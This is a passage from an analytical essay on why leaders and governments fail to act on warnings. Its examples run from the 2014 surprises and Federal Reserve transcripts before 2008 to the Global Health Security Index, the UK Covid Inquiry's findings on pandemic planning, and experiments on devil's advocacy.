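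The report starts with 2014 because of a run of surprises that Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, called "the great wake-up". In February Russia seized Crimea. In April the World Health Organization rejected warnings from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières about Ebola in West Africa. In June Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, and the price of oil started to fall, eventually by about 60 percent. In November hackers attacked Sony Pictures. The report also covers two surprises from 2015, the arrival of large numbers of refugees in Europe and the discovery that Volkswagen had cheated in diesel emissions tests.

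Most interviewees thought the world was changing faster than before, but some disagreed. "Wasn't it ever thus?" one business leader asked. Michael Ignatieff, then a professor at Harvard, warned against seeing anything distinctive about the present. The doubters have a good case, because between November 1989 and December 1991 the Berlin Wall fell, Iraq invaded Kuwait and the Soviet Union broke up. To show that surprises had become more frequent, Gowing and Langdon would have had to count them in earlier periods too, using the same definition.

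### Nine explanations

Gowing and Langdon list nine phrases that interviewees kept repeating. They fall roughly into four kinds:

- **Overload:** being overwhelmed by multiple, intense pressures; cognitive overload.
- **Conformity:** institutional conformity; groupthink; reactionary mind-sets.
- **Fear for one's career:** risk aversion; fear of "career limiting moves".
- **Denial:** wilful blindness; denial; cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict.

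(The report pairs cognitive overload and dissonance as one item, but they are different problems.)

Almost every interviewee complained about a lack of time. One senior civil servant said he was too busy to dictate a note of what a meeting had decided. When the two interviewers repeated this to the chair of a company, the chair replied, "That's silly!" Another chair saw leaders who were unwilling to think about what could happen, and couldn't tell whether they were keeping themselves busy with other things or were too scared. If they were keeping themselves busy, some of the overload results from denial.

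Several interviewees described the consequences of objecting. British civil servants uncomfortable with a minister's request may ask for a written instruction. A former senior Treasury official said that asking for one "can be the end of a relationship or the end of a career". Ignatieff said that the penalties for predicting a disaster that doesn't happen are huge, and that organizations reward people for staying calm.

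A simple calculation shows how strongly this discourages warnings. Suppose an official thinks a danger has a 10 percent chance of proving real. For the official's own career, speaking up pays only if

0.1 × credit for being right > 0.9 × penalty for being wrong.

The credit therefore has to be more than nine times the penalty, even if the danger is well worth preparing for. Silence could also carry a penalty if the disaster happens, but probably a small one if everybody else was silent too.

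One very senior diplomat recognized early that a major crisis with Russia was coming, but received a stream of instructions to "pipe down, shut up, de-escalate and take a back seat". The diplomat went directly to ministers instead and got "a very fair hearing", so in this case the obstacle was below the ministers. Other interviewees blamed ministers who think they know best and dislike being challenged. Both accounts could be true, because officials may suppress a warning when they misjudge what their minister will accept. But this is only the diplomat's side of the story, and whoever gave the instructions may have had a reason, such as not wanting to provoke Russia.

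### Unthinkable or unpalatable?

Gowing and Langdon distinguish two kinds of surprise. A "black swan" is an event that nobody knew was possible. A "black elephant" is a danger that people know about and ignore. Many interviewees, especially from public service, thought most of the recent surprises were elephants and suggested that "unpalatable" was a better word than "unthinkable". Gowing and Langdon agreed, on balance, about the cases they had examined. They concluded that there had been advance signs of the events in Crimea, Islamic State's rise, the Ebola outbreak and the fall in the oil price, but that leaders did not want to act on them.

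This moves the failure from the first of the four steps to the later ones, close to what Arthur C. Clarke called a failure of nerve. The evidence is much better for some cases than for others. Ebola fits well, because a credible organization gave a warning and the responsible agency rejected it. The refugee crisis fits too, as *Groupthink is depriving the West of vision* (2016) says European leaders dismissed warnings from two international agencies as too extreme to take seriously.

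Crimea is a less clear case. Some intelligence agencies in NATO countries had noticed ominous signs, but none shared its evidence with the allies in a form they could act on. That could reflect poor coordination as much as reluctance to consider the threat. The fall in the oil price is the weakest case. The report first describes it as having no apparent early warning from Saudi Arabia, but later includes it among the events with advance signals. Cheaper oil was also good news for countries that import it, so their governments had little reason to find the idea unpalatable.

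Advance signals are weak evidence in any case if, as Wirtz's reading of Betts implies, they precede every major failure.

"Unpalatable" also covers several states of mind. Aron Cramer, who ran Business for Social Responsibility, an association of companies, described people who explain away facts that would force them to act against their own interests. By contrast, a senior analyst of the 2008 financial crisis said people in the City of London "weren't remotely in denial" and would readily admit that things were getting risky, but thought they would get out before the crash. Better evidence might change the minds of the people Cramer described, but it would not change the behavior of a banker who already expects a crash and is being paid to stay in the market.

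The analyst summed up the bankers' attitude as having to keep dancing while the music was still going. Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, had told the Financial Times much the same thing in July 2007, before the worst of the crisis, so his remark supports the analyst's account of at least one banker. But the analyst was describing the bankers' thinking later, and may have been repeating Prince's famous line.

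A third attitude, which is often sensible, is to believe the warning but delay acting on it. A former diplomat said prudent ministers put off a costly decision until the last safe moment, because the problem may go away, but they sometimes misjudge when that moment is.

Civil servants also had a reason to prefer the word "unpalatable", which implies that they had given the warnings and that their ministers had been unwilling to face them.

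### Does conformity win promotion?

The report's boldest claim is that people become senior leaders by conforming, and that the same habit leaves them unable to cope with events that don't fit the usual pattern. In *The leadership challenge*, an editor's note on the research, Philps (2016) summarizes the claim as conformity helping a career but destroying vision.

Interviewees from business and government described pressures toward conformity and caution. One chief executive said new recruits face huge psychological pressure to conform. A senior public servant said managers, officials and military officers "advance by doing the conventional very well". Paul Polman, then chief executive of Unilever and one of the few to speak on the record, said of executives that "the more they get paid the less risk they take".

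Many interviewees mentioned Antony Jenkins. Barclays made him chief executive in 2012 to change its aggressive culture, then dismissed him less than three years later because, the board said, the bank needed more dynamism. His dismissal shows that reform is risky for the reformer, but it has little to do with foreseeing events.

The claim is plausible, but the interviews can't test it. A test would compare people who were promoted with equally able people who were passed over, or leaders who rose through an organization with leaders hired from outside. Gowing and Langdon chose their sixty interviewees for their seniority, so even those who complained about conformists at the top had reached it themselves, and few of the sixty can have had their careers ended by a warning they gave.

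Interviewees also used "risk aversion" to mean avoiding controversy. A leader averse to disasters would welcome warnings and might even prepare too much. The leaders they described accepted a greater risk of disaster to protect themselves from being wrong alone.

### How far to trust the interviews

The most serious weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Even if 50 of the 60 leaders had complained about pressure to conform, this would not explain why some organizations were surprised if leaders of organizations that saw the same events coming would have complained just as often. That is quite possible, since people in most large organizations complain about conformity and a lack of time. The pair could have started by comparing Médecins Sans Frontières and the refugee agencies, which gave warnings, with the organizations that rejected them. The report also mostly uses words like "many"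 and "a majority" instead of counting how many interviewees gave each explanation.

The interviewers may have influenced some of the answers. They let each person talk freely for the first 30 or 40 minutes and usually waited until the last third of the meeting to share their interim findings, but they then counted agreement with those findings as support. They also report asking whether they were right to be "staggered how narrow-minded and one dimensional the corporate sector is", and that executives often said yes.

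Anonymity probably made officials more candid, since few would have described being told to shut up if their names were attached. But readers can't tell whether a "very senior" official worked on Crimea or only read about it, or how many quotations come from the same person.

Memory is also a problem, because the interviews took place about a year after the events of 2014 and about seven years after the financial crisis. Naomi Smith, CIMA's former head of public policy, said many accountants would say after a crisis that "we all knew what was going to happen, but no-one listened to us". Some no doubt did know, but Fischhoff's experiments suggest that others would sincerely say so even if they had not. Only a document from before the crisis could show who had known.

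Leaders who failed to foresee an event would rather blame the speed of change than their own judgment. Gowing and Langdon accept this explanation too readily when they write that leadership has not necessarily failed, because "the world has moved on dramatically". Statements that embarrass the speaker are more credible. One former foreign minister admitted that in 2014 some people had stared at the television in disbelief because what they saw didn't match their assumptions.

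CIMA also had an interest in the report's conclusions. It provided money and introductions, and the report presents CIMA's own accounting principles as a promising way to encourage challenge inside organizations. The pair concede there is "no clear answer yet" on whether such measures reduce conformity, and they describe their proposed remedies in general as "untested thoughts with a certain random quality".

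The book that followed, also called *Thinking the Unthinkable* (2018), draws on hundreds of interviews and conversations. Langdon told HR magazine that they recorded all their interviews with business leaders and that a professor made sure the data were properly analyzed. This should reduce misquotation and careless summaries. But the same bias can affect every interview, so interviewing more people doesn't make up for the missing comparison group.

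The magazine also credits the pair with predicting the Brexit vote in their 2016 article, but they open it by saying only that a majority "could" vote to leave. The polls were close and the date was set, so seeing that result as possible took little foresight, although the pair say that many companies had not considered it until a few weeks earlier.

### What Federal Reserve officials said at the time

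Researchers can avoid relying on memory by using records made before anyone knew the outcome. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, publishes transcripts of its meetings about five years later. Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (*Seeing Like the Fed*, 2017) used these transcripts to study why the committee was so slow to recognize the 2008 financial crisis.

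An earlier version of the study, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2014), used a topic model to analyze the transcripts from 2000 to 2008. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to appear together, so it can show which subjects dominated the meetings and whether people discussed them together. Macroeconomics dominated throughout. Committee members also talked about the various parts of the crisis, but only as separate subjects.

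The crisis was so dangerous because lenders had packaged mortgages into securities and sold them on. When homeowners defaulted, the losses spread to financial institutions and then threatened the wider economy. An economist who thinks about a housing slump in macroeconomic terms might ask how much it will reduce construction and consumer spending, get a fairly reassuring answer, and never ask who owns the mortgages.

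Fligstein and colleagues also found that the committee generally interpreted uncomfortable facts positively and treated unusual ones as marginal or normal. Even after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, members showed little recognition that a serious economic meltdown was under way. They met the next day and left their main interest rate unchanged.

Denial could explain the positive interpretations, as some of Gowing and Langdon's interviewees would expect, but it doesn't easily explain why the subjects stayed separate, since members were willing to discuss each unwelcome fact on its own. The pattern is closer to the Apollo fire, where engineers had the facts but didn't combine them. Officials can recall in an interview that they were told to keep quiet, but interviews would probably have missed this failure because nobody can remember a question that never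 occurred to anyone.

Golub, Kaya and Reay examined many of the same transcripts in *The Federal Reserve in the Run-Up to the 2008 Financial Crisis* (2015) and put more weight on attention. They found that policymakers and staff knew about the relevant financial market developments but seldom discussed them. Their summary on VoxEU lists prominent commentators who had warned publicly, including the investor Warren Buffett in 2003 and the IMF's Rajan in 2005. If they are right, the Federal Reserve failed mainly at the third step, by ranking the danger too low. The two explanations are compatible, because a shared framework also affects what a committee thinks is worth discussing.

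The framework did not mislead everyone. Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve’s 2008 Meeting Transcripts* identifies five people who seem to have broadly understood the situation in 2008. They include William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's markets group, and Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed. Yellen is a macroeconomist, so training in macroeconomics can't by itself explain why others missed the danger.

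Transcripts have weaknesses too. Committee members have known since 1993 that the public will eventually read their words, which may make them more guarded. The researchers also chose an institution that had failed and read its transcripts knowing the outcome. The committee's 1998 meetings would be a useful comparison, because that year the Federal Reserve recognized that the failure of one hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, could damage the financial system and helped arrange the fund's rescue. If members connected the relevant subjects then, Fligstein and colleagues would need to explain what changed afterward.

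### Other officials' accounts

Christopher Elliott, a retired British major general, interviewed scores of senior military insiders for *High Command* (2015), a book about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Gowing and Langdon quote his conclusion that the Ministry of Defence discouraged initiative and that "the system was allowed to run the individuals". His account of conformity closely matches theirs. Some people in the defense establishment dismissed it because of his rank rather than his evidence, calling him a "two-star who never really made it".

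Fear for one's career has the widest support of the four kinds of explanation. IMF staff described it to the IMF's evaluators, and so did the employees Detert and Edmondson studied. But people in all of these studies were reporting their own experience or their colleagues', so their agreement is better evidence that the fear is common than that it causes organizations to miss disasters.

When former British ministers testified to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in June 2023, they gave a different kind of explanation for Britain's poor preparation. David Cameron, prime minister from 2010 to 2016, said the government had spent much more time preparing for pandemic flu than for other respiratory diseases. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, said British doctrine had been to plan for the consequences of a disaster instead of trying to stop it. Both described a mistaken assumption,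 much as Fligstein and colleagues did for the Federal Reserve. Politicians can admit an honest mistake in public more easily than they can admit having ignored a warning, so the government's planning documents from before 2020 are better evidence than the testimony.

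## Why did countries rated best prepared fare badly against COVID-19?

Experts considered the UK one of the best prepared countries in the world before the pandemic, though its former ministers later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry about their mistaken assumptions. In October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases, researchers published the first Global Health Security Index (GHS Index), which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. More than a million Americans and over 225,000 people in the UK later died with COVID-19.

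The United States and Britain alone can't show whether a ranking of 195 countries was wrong. If high scores generally went with fewer deaths, we need to explain why these two countries were exceptions, and if not, why the index failed to predict deaths.

### What the index measured

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They scored each country from 0 to 100 in six categories: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment". The last category covers political and social conditions that make a country more vulnerable, such as ineffective government. The United States scored 83.5 overall and the UK 77.9, while Equatorial Guinea came last with 16.2. The average was about 40, and the researchers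 concluded that no country was fully prepared.

The researchers who compiled the Global Health Security Index used only public information, so a country could earn credit for a bad plan it had published and none for a good system that nobody had written up. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, describe the index as an inventory of resources and plans, and say its makers never intended it to predict how countries would respond in a crisis. That description is fair, but governments want such an inventory because they expect those resources and plans to save lives, so it makes sense to check whether they did.

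### Did higher scores go with more deaths?

At first, countries with higher preparedness scores did report more COVID-19 deaths per head, as several teams found within months of the outbreak. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, repeated the comparison at four dates for 20 European countries (the UK and the larger members of the European Union). A correlation of +1 would mean deaths rose perfectly in step with scores, and −1 would mean deaths fell perfectly in step as scores rose.

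| Date | Correlation between score and deaths per head |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

The scores had not changed, so the spread of the virus caused the reversal. In July 2020, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates. A year later they were among the five with the highest. The early studies had partly measured which countries the virus reached first. Goldschmidt cites Vietnam as another example of judging too soon. Commentators praised it for managing so well with a score of only 49.1, and it mostly reported single-digit daily cases until April 2021. By September it had more than 13,000 a day.

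The later figures don't prove that the index worked, either. With 20 countries, the margin of error around −0.71 runs from roughly −0.88 to −0.39. A more serious problem is that rich countries tend to score well. In July 2021 the index had a correlation of −0.69 with excess mortality (deaths above the normal number for the period), while national income per head had a correlation of −0.71. Ranking these countries by wealth would therefore have predicted excess mortality equally well.

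### Adjusting for missing deaths and for age

Ledesma and colleagues compared 183 countries and tried to correct two distortions that make well-prepared countries look worse than they are.

Countries with good laboratories and death records record a larger share of their COVID-19 deaths. In countries with weak testing, reported deaths have often been too low by a factor of 50 or more. The study therefore used excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which don't depend on diagnosis.

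Rich countries also have older populations, and COVID-19 is far more dangerous to the old. To allow for this, the researchers worked out how many people each country would have lost if its residents had died of COVID-19 at American rates for their age. They then divided the country's excess deaths by that number:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (American death rate × people in the group).

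Suppose two countries of 10 million people each had 20,000 excess deaths, but 5 percent of people in the first were over 65, compared with 20 percent in the second. If the reference death rate were 0.05 percent for people under 65 and 1.5 percent for everyone older, the first country would have 12,250 expected deaths and the second 34,000. The ratio of excess deaths to expected deaths would be 1.6 in the first and 0.6 in the second. Although deaths per head were the same, the second country did much better at protecting its people, given their ages.

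The correlation between the index and excess deaths was +0.11 before adjusting for age, indistinguishable from zero, and −0.39 afterward. Counting the missing deaths was therefore not enough to show a link between higher scores and fewer deaths, and most of the change came from the age adjustment. The link remained after adjusting for national income, with each five extra points on the index associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The population-weighted world average was 1.79.

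### What remains disputed

The result depends heavily on the source of the excess-death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research center in Seattle. When they substituted estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist, the link between the index and the ratio disappeared.

The three sets of estimates differ most for countries that scored below 40, where the institute's are generally two to three times as high as the WHO's. Many of those countries lack reliable death records, so all three groups filled the gaps with statistical models. The researchers suspect that the WHO and The Economist relied too much on reported deaths, and they cite a study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a model can also overestimate deaths. A model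 that fills gaps using variables that track the quality of a country's health system will tend to estimate more deaths in badly prepared countries, whether or not those deaths occurred.

Three of the study's eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so they had an interest in vindicating the index, but they also published the unfavorable results. In all three sets of figures, high scores were not associated with worse outcomes once age was taken into account. It is still unclear whether they were associated with better ones.

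In a 2022 study in The Lancet, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues examined estimated infections, including undiagnosed ones, in 177 countries up to September 2021. They found that measures of preparedness did not predict infection rates, but that infections were lower where people trusted their government and, especially, each other. They estimated that if trust itself caused the difference, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13 percent of infections, and doing the same for trust in other people about 40 percent. Assuming that trust was the cause is a big assumption, because trusting societies also tend to have less corruption and inequality. Ledesma and colleagues found a similar link with public confidence in government, but none with trust in medical advice after they adjusted for income.

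### The United States as an outlier

Even in the study most favorable to the index, the United States, which the index ranked first, had only the 41st lowest ratio among the 57 high-income countries. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand had some of the lowest ratios.

Risk environment was the only category of the index in which higher scores went with fewer deaths under all three sets of figures, and the United States ranked only 30th in it among the same countries. One measure in that category, government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60 with deaths, among the strongest in the study. Whether a country exercised its response plans had a correlation of only −0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance. A government's ability to carry out its decisions seems to have mattered more than whether it had rehearsed its plans, although comparisons between whole countries can't establish cause.

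Ledesma and colleagues attribute the poor American result to the country's failure to use the capacity it had. Early rules delayed the rollout of diagnostic tests, states followed different strategies, and officials gave the public mixed messages. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it with their data.

### Britain's two scenarios

The best evidence on the UK comes from the public inquiry chaired by Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, which could compel officials to hand over documents and testify under oath. In the inquiry's *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She also accepted two expert witnesses' view that nobody could reasonably have expected the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale.

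The UK's only pandemic strategy was a 2011 plan for influenza that the Department of Health never updated. Planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 percent of the sick would die, which in 2020 would have meant about 837,500 deaths. They were to be ready for as many as 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. Hallett points out that when officials called the UK well prepared, they meant that it should be able to manage deaths on that scale, not that it could prevent them.

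Officials had also imagined a new disease other than influenza, but only a small outbreak of one. The government's 2019 risk assessment gave these worst cases:

| Scenario | Deaths | People made ill or otherwise harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 820,000 | 32.8 million |
| Emerging infectious disease | 200 | 2,000 |

COVID-19 fell in the large gap between the department's two scenarios. The department had based the second on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Its expert committee had said that an outbreak like SARS was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything worse. Planners in effect treated the most severe outbreak the committee could assess as the worst that could happen.

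Hallett rejected, with good reason, several witnesses' claim that COVID-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan". Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, had appeared in 2012 and caused a large outbreak in South Korea in 2015. The WHO put SARS and MERS on its list of urgent research priorities in 2017, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown disease that might cause the next pandemic. The first of the four steps had therefore been taken, though mostly by scientists outside the offices that wrote the British scenarios.

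The planners' best defense is that influenza was the greatest single threat, as experts throughout the West agreed. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the risk assessments, said it did not have the staff to develop many pandemic scenarios. But the unit could have added one for a virus that spread like influenza and had no vaccine or drug. That scenario would have shown planners that they needed large-scale testing and contact tracing, which would also have helped against many other diseases.

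### Why nobody planned to stop the spread

The UK's 2011 strategy stated that containing a new influenza virus would almost certainly be impossible, either abroad or on its arrival in the country. The government would therefore encourage healthy people to carry on as normal for as long as possible, while taking basic precautions. The strategy did not mention suppression, which means reducing infections enough to reverse an epidemic's growth.

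This judgment was defensible for influenza. People usually infect others within a few days of catching it, so contact tracers struggle to keep up. In the emerging-disease scenario, planners assumed the opposite, that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. They therefore had a method for stopping a small outbreak but not a large one, and nobody asked what would happen if a traceable disease spread too widely for the available tracers. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the National Health Service (NHS) set up four centers in England for patients with dangerous airborne diseases, each of which routinely had two beds.

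Planners also seem to have mistaken a worst case for a forecast. The epidemiologist John Edmunds told the inquiry that the influenza scenario described an epidemic that nobody had tried to slow. The risk assessment included that caveat, because the effect of any countermeasures was hard to predict. But the planners who used the figures concentrated on coping with the deaths. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to David Cameron in October 2013 that officials used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but less consistently for preventing them. He raised the point twice more in 2014.

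Matt Hancock told the inquiry that this doctrine was a much bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. He had an interest in blaming a strategy he inherited, and he had been responsible for it for about 18 months when the pandemic began, but his argument is a good one. A serious plan to stop a deadly influenza would have included testing, isolation and financial support for people who stayed at home, all of which the government had to improvise in 2020. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, said he "half" agreed, because the country also needed a practical plan for when attempts to stop a disease fail.

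A national lockdown may be the one measure that British planners failed to imagine. George Osborne, chancellor of the exchequer until 2016, said that no Western finance ministry he knew of had planned for the whole population to stay at home for months, and that nobody had thought it possible until China did it. Ministers had come close to the idea in February 2017, when a committee of the National Security Council agreed that the government should consider whether to encourage everyone except essential workers to stay at home in a pandemic.

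### The exercises

That meeting followed two exercises that had shown officials much of what was missing. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS in England that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's 2015 outbreak, in which the authorities had quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

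The Department of Health did not assign the actions to anyone. Its most senior civil servant, Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that some had been partly carried out, but the Korean briefing and the work on quarantine were never finished. This is much harder to excuse than the lack of a national testing system, because a briefing paper would have taken an official a few weeks and was worth writing even if a large MERS outbreak was very unlikely.

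Exercise Cygnus, that October, was far bigger. Over three days, more than 950 people from government departments, the NHS and other bodies responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, so nobody could practice stopping the virus early. Even so, the exercise's report concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

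What followed is a good example of how an organization can accept a warning and still lose it:

- In February 2017, the National Security Council committee discussed Cygnus without mentioning that conclusion. It did ask for work on a range of scenarios and on more radical ways to control transmission.
- In March, the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the work. Its plan covered such things as hospital care, staff absence and the handling of bodies, but it left out the scenarios, the radical measures and the idea of keeping non-essential workers at home.
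- In August, Hammond warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources to the program.
- The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when the government was busy preparing to leave the European Union, possibly without a deal. Its next meeting after that was on 23 January 2020, the day China locked down Wuhan.

The committee never met again. Hancock said that when he learned about Cygnus and the board, he was reassured that a structure existed to deal with the problems. The government had apparently come to rely on the board's existence rather than on its work.

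Officials had ranked influenza first on the national list of risks. The briefing Hancock received on his first day put the chance of a pandemic at 3 percent a year and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. So officials had ranked the risk high enough, at least on paper. The failure came at the fourth step, when preparation had to compete for staff with problems that had deadlines.

The people who would have had to carry out many of the plans also knew little about the results. Only 8 of 42 local emergency planning forums took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another organization went to court in 2020, and did not hear of Alice until 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

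### Was it groupthink?

Hallett writes that "groupthink" often undermined the advice ministers received, and that advisers did not have enough freedom to dissent. There is good evidence that the focus on influenza was a shared assumption. Sally Davies, the chief medical officer for England from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about including other diseases in the 2011 strategy. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary for almost six years, did not remember anyone telling him that the strategy needed updating. Experts in other Western countries shared the assumption, so a second opinion from abroad would probably not have helped.

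As with the IMF's economists, though, a shared assumption is not groupthink in Janis's sense. Walport put his doubts in writing to the prime minister. Participants in Exercise Alice asked about South Korea, and those in Exercise Cygnus reported that the UK was not ready. In these cases people expressed their criticism openly, but it was lost in the system.

One of the inquiry's ten recommendations is that governments regularly bring in external "red teams" to challenge their evidence, plans and advice. This should help more with shared assumptions than with lost criticism. An outsider might well have asked why the worst case for a new disease was 200 deaths. A red team would have done less about the unfinished actions from Alice, which nobody disputed. Hallett's recommendations on exercises look more useful for those. Governments would have to publish the findings within three months and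 an action plan within six, so that anyone could see what they had not done.

The government replied in January 2025, agreeing that its plans needed more outside challenge and promising a national pandemic exercise. It held the exercise, named Pegasus, that autumn. Cygnus was also a large and serious exercise, so Pegasus will be better judged by what officials have done about its findings two or three years later.

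### The delay of early 2020

The inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, covers the decisions made after the virus appeared. Hallett judged that all four UK governments had done too little, too late. In her view, they should have recognized the danger by the end of January 2020, and they largely wasted February. On 16 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, advised people to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 23 March he ordered them to stay at home.

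The most widely reported finding was that a lockdown on 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, nearly half the total for the first wave. This matches a 2021 model by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London, who estimated that locking down a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. Their range for the second figure was 15,900 to 38,400, which implies that about 10,000 to 33,000 lives would have been saved.

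If infections roughly double in a week, a lockdown that starts a week earlier begins with half as many infected people, and about half as many infections and deaths follow. Such an estimate therefore depends on how fast the virus was still spreading between 16 and 23 March, when many people had already begun to stay at home.

Critics think the model gets that week wrong. The statisticians Simon Wood and Ernst Wit rebuilt it in 2021 and relaxed some of its assumptions. The original allowed the trend in transmission to change only on selected dates, mostly those of government announcements. In their version, infections were probably already falling some days before the lockdown began. They concluded that the original model provided no sound basis for claims about how many people would have died under a different timetable.

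Their objection casts strong doubt on the number, which is less certain than the headlines suggested, but it does much less to weaken the criticism of the delay. If infections fell because people followed the advice of 16 March, giving that advice a week or two earlier would also have saved many lives. Hallett herself thought that earlier and milder measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

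Officials also had very poor information. Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that they were "flying more blind than you would wish to". But the earlier failures were partly to blame, because a country that has not planned for mass testing cannot tell how fast a new disease is spreading.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan had prepared to stop a coronavirus because earlier ones had hurt them. After MERS killed 38 people in 2015, South Korea added hospital isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It was finding and isolating cases in January 2020. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS, restricted travel early and traced and quarantined people who might have been exposed. When Goldschmidt was writing, the American death rate from COVID-19 was more than 80 times Taiwan's. That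 gap narrowed later in 2022, when the omicron variant spread through Taiwan, but by then most people there had been vaccinated.

Britain's experience had been much gentler. It had one confirmed case of SARS and three of Ebola, with no onward spread. The swine flu of 2009 was mild, which Hallett thinks gave officials a false sense of security. The report on Cygnus found that participants relied on their memories of swine flu when they should have consulted the plans. The experiments on rare events would lead us to expect this, since British officials had experienced several outbreaks but never a bad one.

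The countries that fared badly could have learned from outbreaks elsewhere. A 2005 report by Britain's Health Protection Agency recorded that contact tracing, quarantine and isolation had controlled SARS abroad, even without a vaccine or a rapid test. But the report influenced Britain less than frightening outbreaks at home influenced South Korea and Taiwan.

Experience is probably not the whole explanation. Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could control arrivals more easily than most of Europe, although Britain is an island too. A proper test would also include places such as Canada, where SARS killed 44 people in 2003. The inquiry heard only that there may be lessons in the East Asian response, and two successful cases can't support much more than that.

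### Wrong measures, unused capacity or the wrong disease?

People have offered three explanations for why countries with high scores had poor results, and they are easy to confuse. The index may have measured the wrong things, governments may have failed to use the capabilities they had, or they may have planned for the wrong disease. Each explanation fits some of the evidence better than the other two do.

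The first explanation fits the index as a whole. Its makers could check whether a country had a plan, but not whether the plan would help. Hallett suggests that anyone who heard that the UK was prepared should have asked "prepared for what?", and that the only honest answer was that it was prepared to carry out the 2011 strategy. Goldschmidt doubts that any index could solve the problem, because it would have to predict years ahead what governments would choose to do. That is too pessimistic if government effectiveness predicts results as well as it seems to, since researchers can measure it in advance.

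Unused capacity explains the failure of the United States better than that of Britain. The United States had excellent laboratories but failed to use their capacity because its rules slowed testing. Britain had no system for mass contact tracing. Its strongest example of an unused resource is what it had learned from the Alice and Cygnus exercises.

The third explanation fits Britain best, but only in the broader form that Hancock gave it, because assuming that nobody could stop the spread did more harm than planning for the wrong virus. It helps to explain why Britain did worse than South Korea, which had prepared for a coronavirus. But it can't easily explain why Britain did worse than Denmark, where experts had also considered influenza the main threat. Denmark recorded fewer deaths than normal for part of the pandemic.

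## What gets an organization to act on an unwelcome scenario?

Inquiries often respond to a surprise by recommending ways to challenge officials' assumptions. The 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to make imagination routine, and Baroness Hallett wanted governments to bring in outside red teams. Psychologists have tested some remedies in experiments, and governments have used others for decades. Most of these remedies help an organization think of a scenario or take it seriously, the first two of the four steps, but fewer help it rank the scenario above other concerns or act on it.

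### Assigned and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. Appointing one mainly helps with the second step, because a group that hears a good case for a scenario may start to believe it is possible.

In 1990 the management scholar Charles Schwenk combined the existing experiments on devil's advocacy in a meta-analysis. Typically, participants made a judgment after reading an expert's recommendation, and some also read a critique of it. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. But reading a critique of a stranger's report is easier than listening to a colleague attack your own plan.

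The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. Each learned that two others also favored a low award. In some sessions another person argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance, so the sincere and assigned critics made identical ones.

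Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that, in their earlier comparison, the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of more support for their original view. In their new experiment, participants knew that the devil's advocate believed the assigned argument, knew that the advocate did not believe it, or did not know either way. A sincere dissenter with no assigned role prompted more and better solutions than all three kinds of advocate. Since even an advocate known to believe the argument was less effective, the role itself seems to weaken the message.

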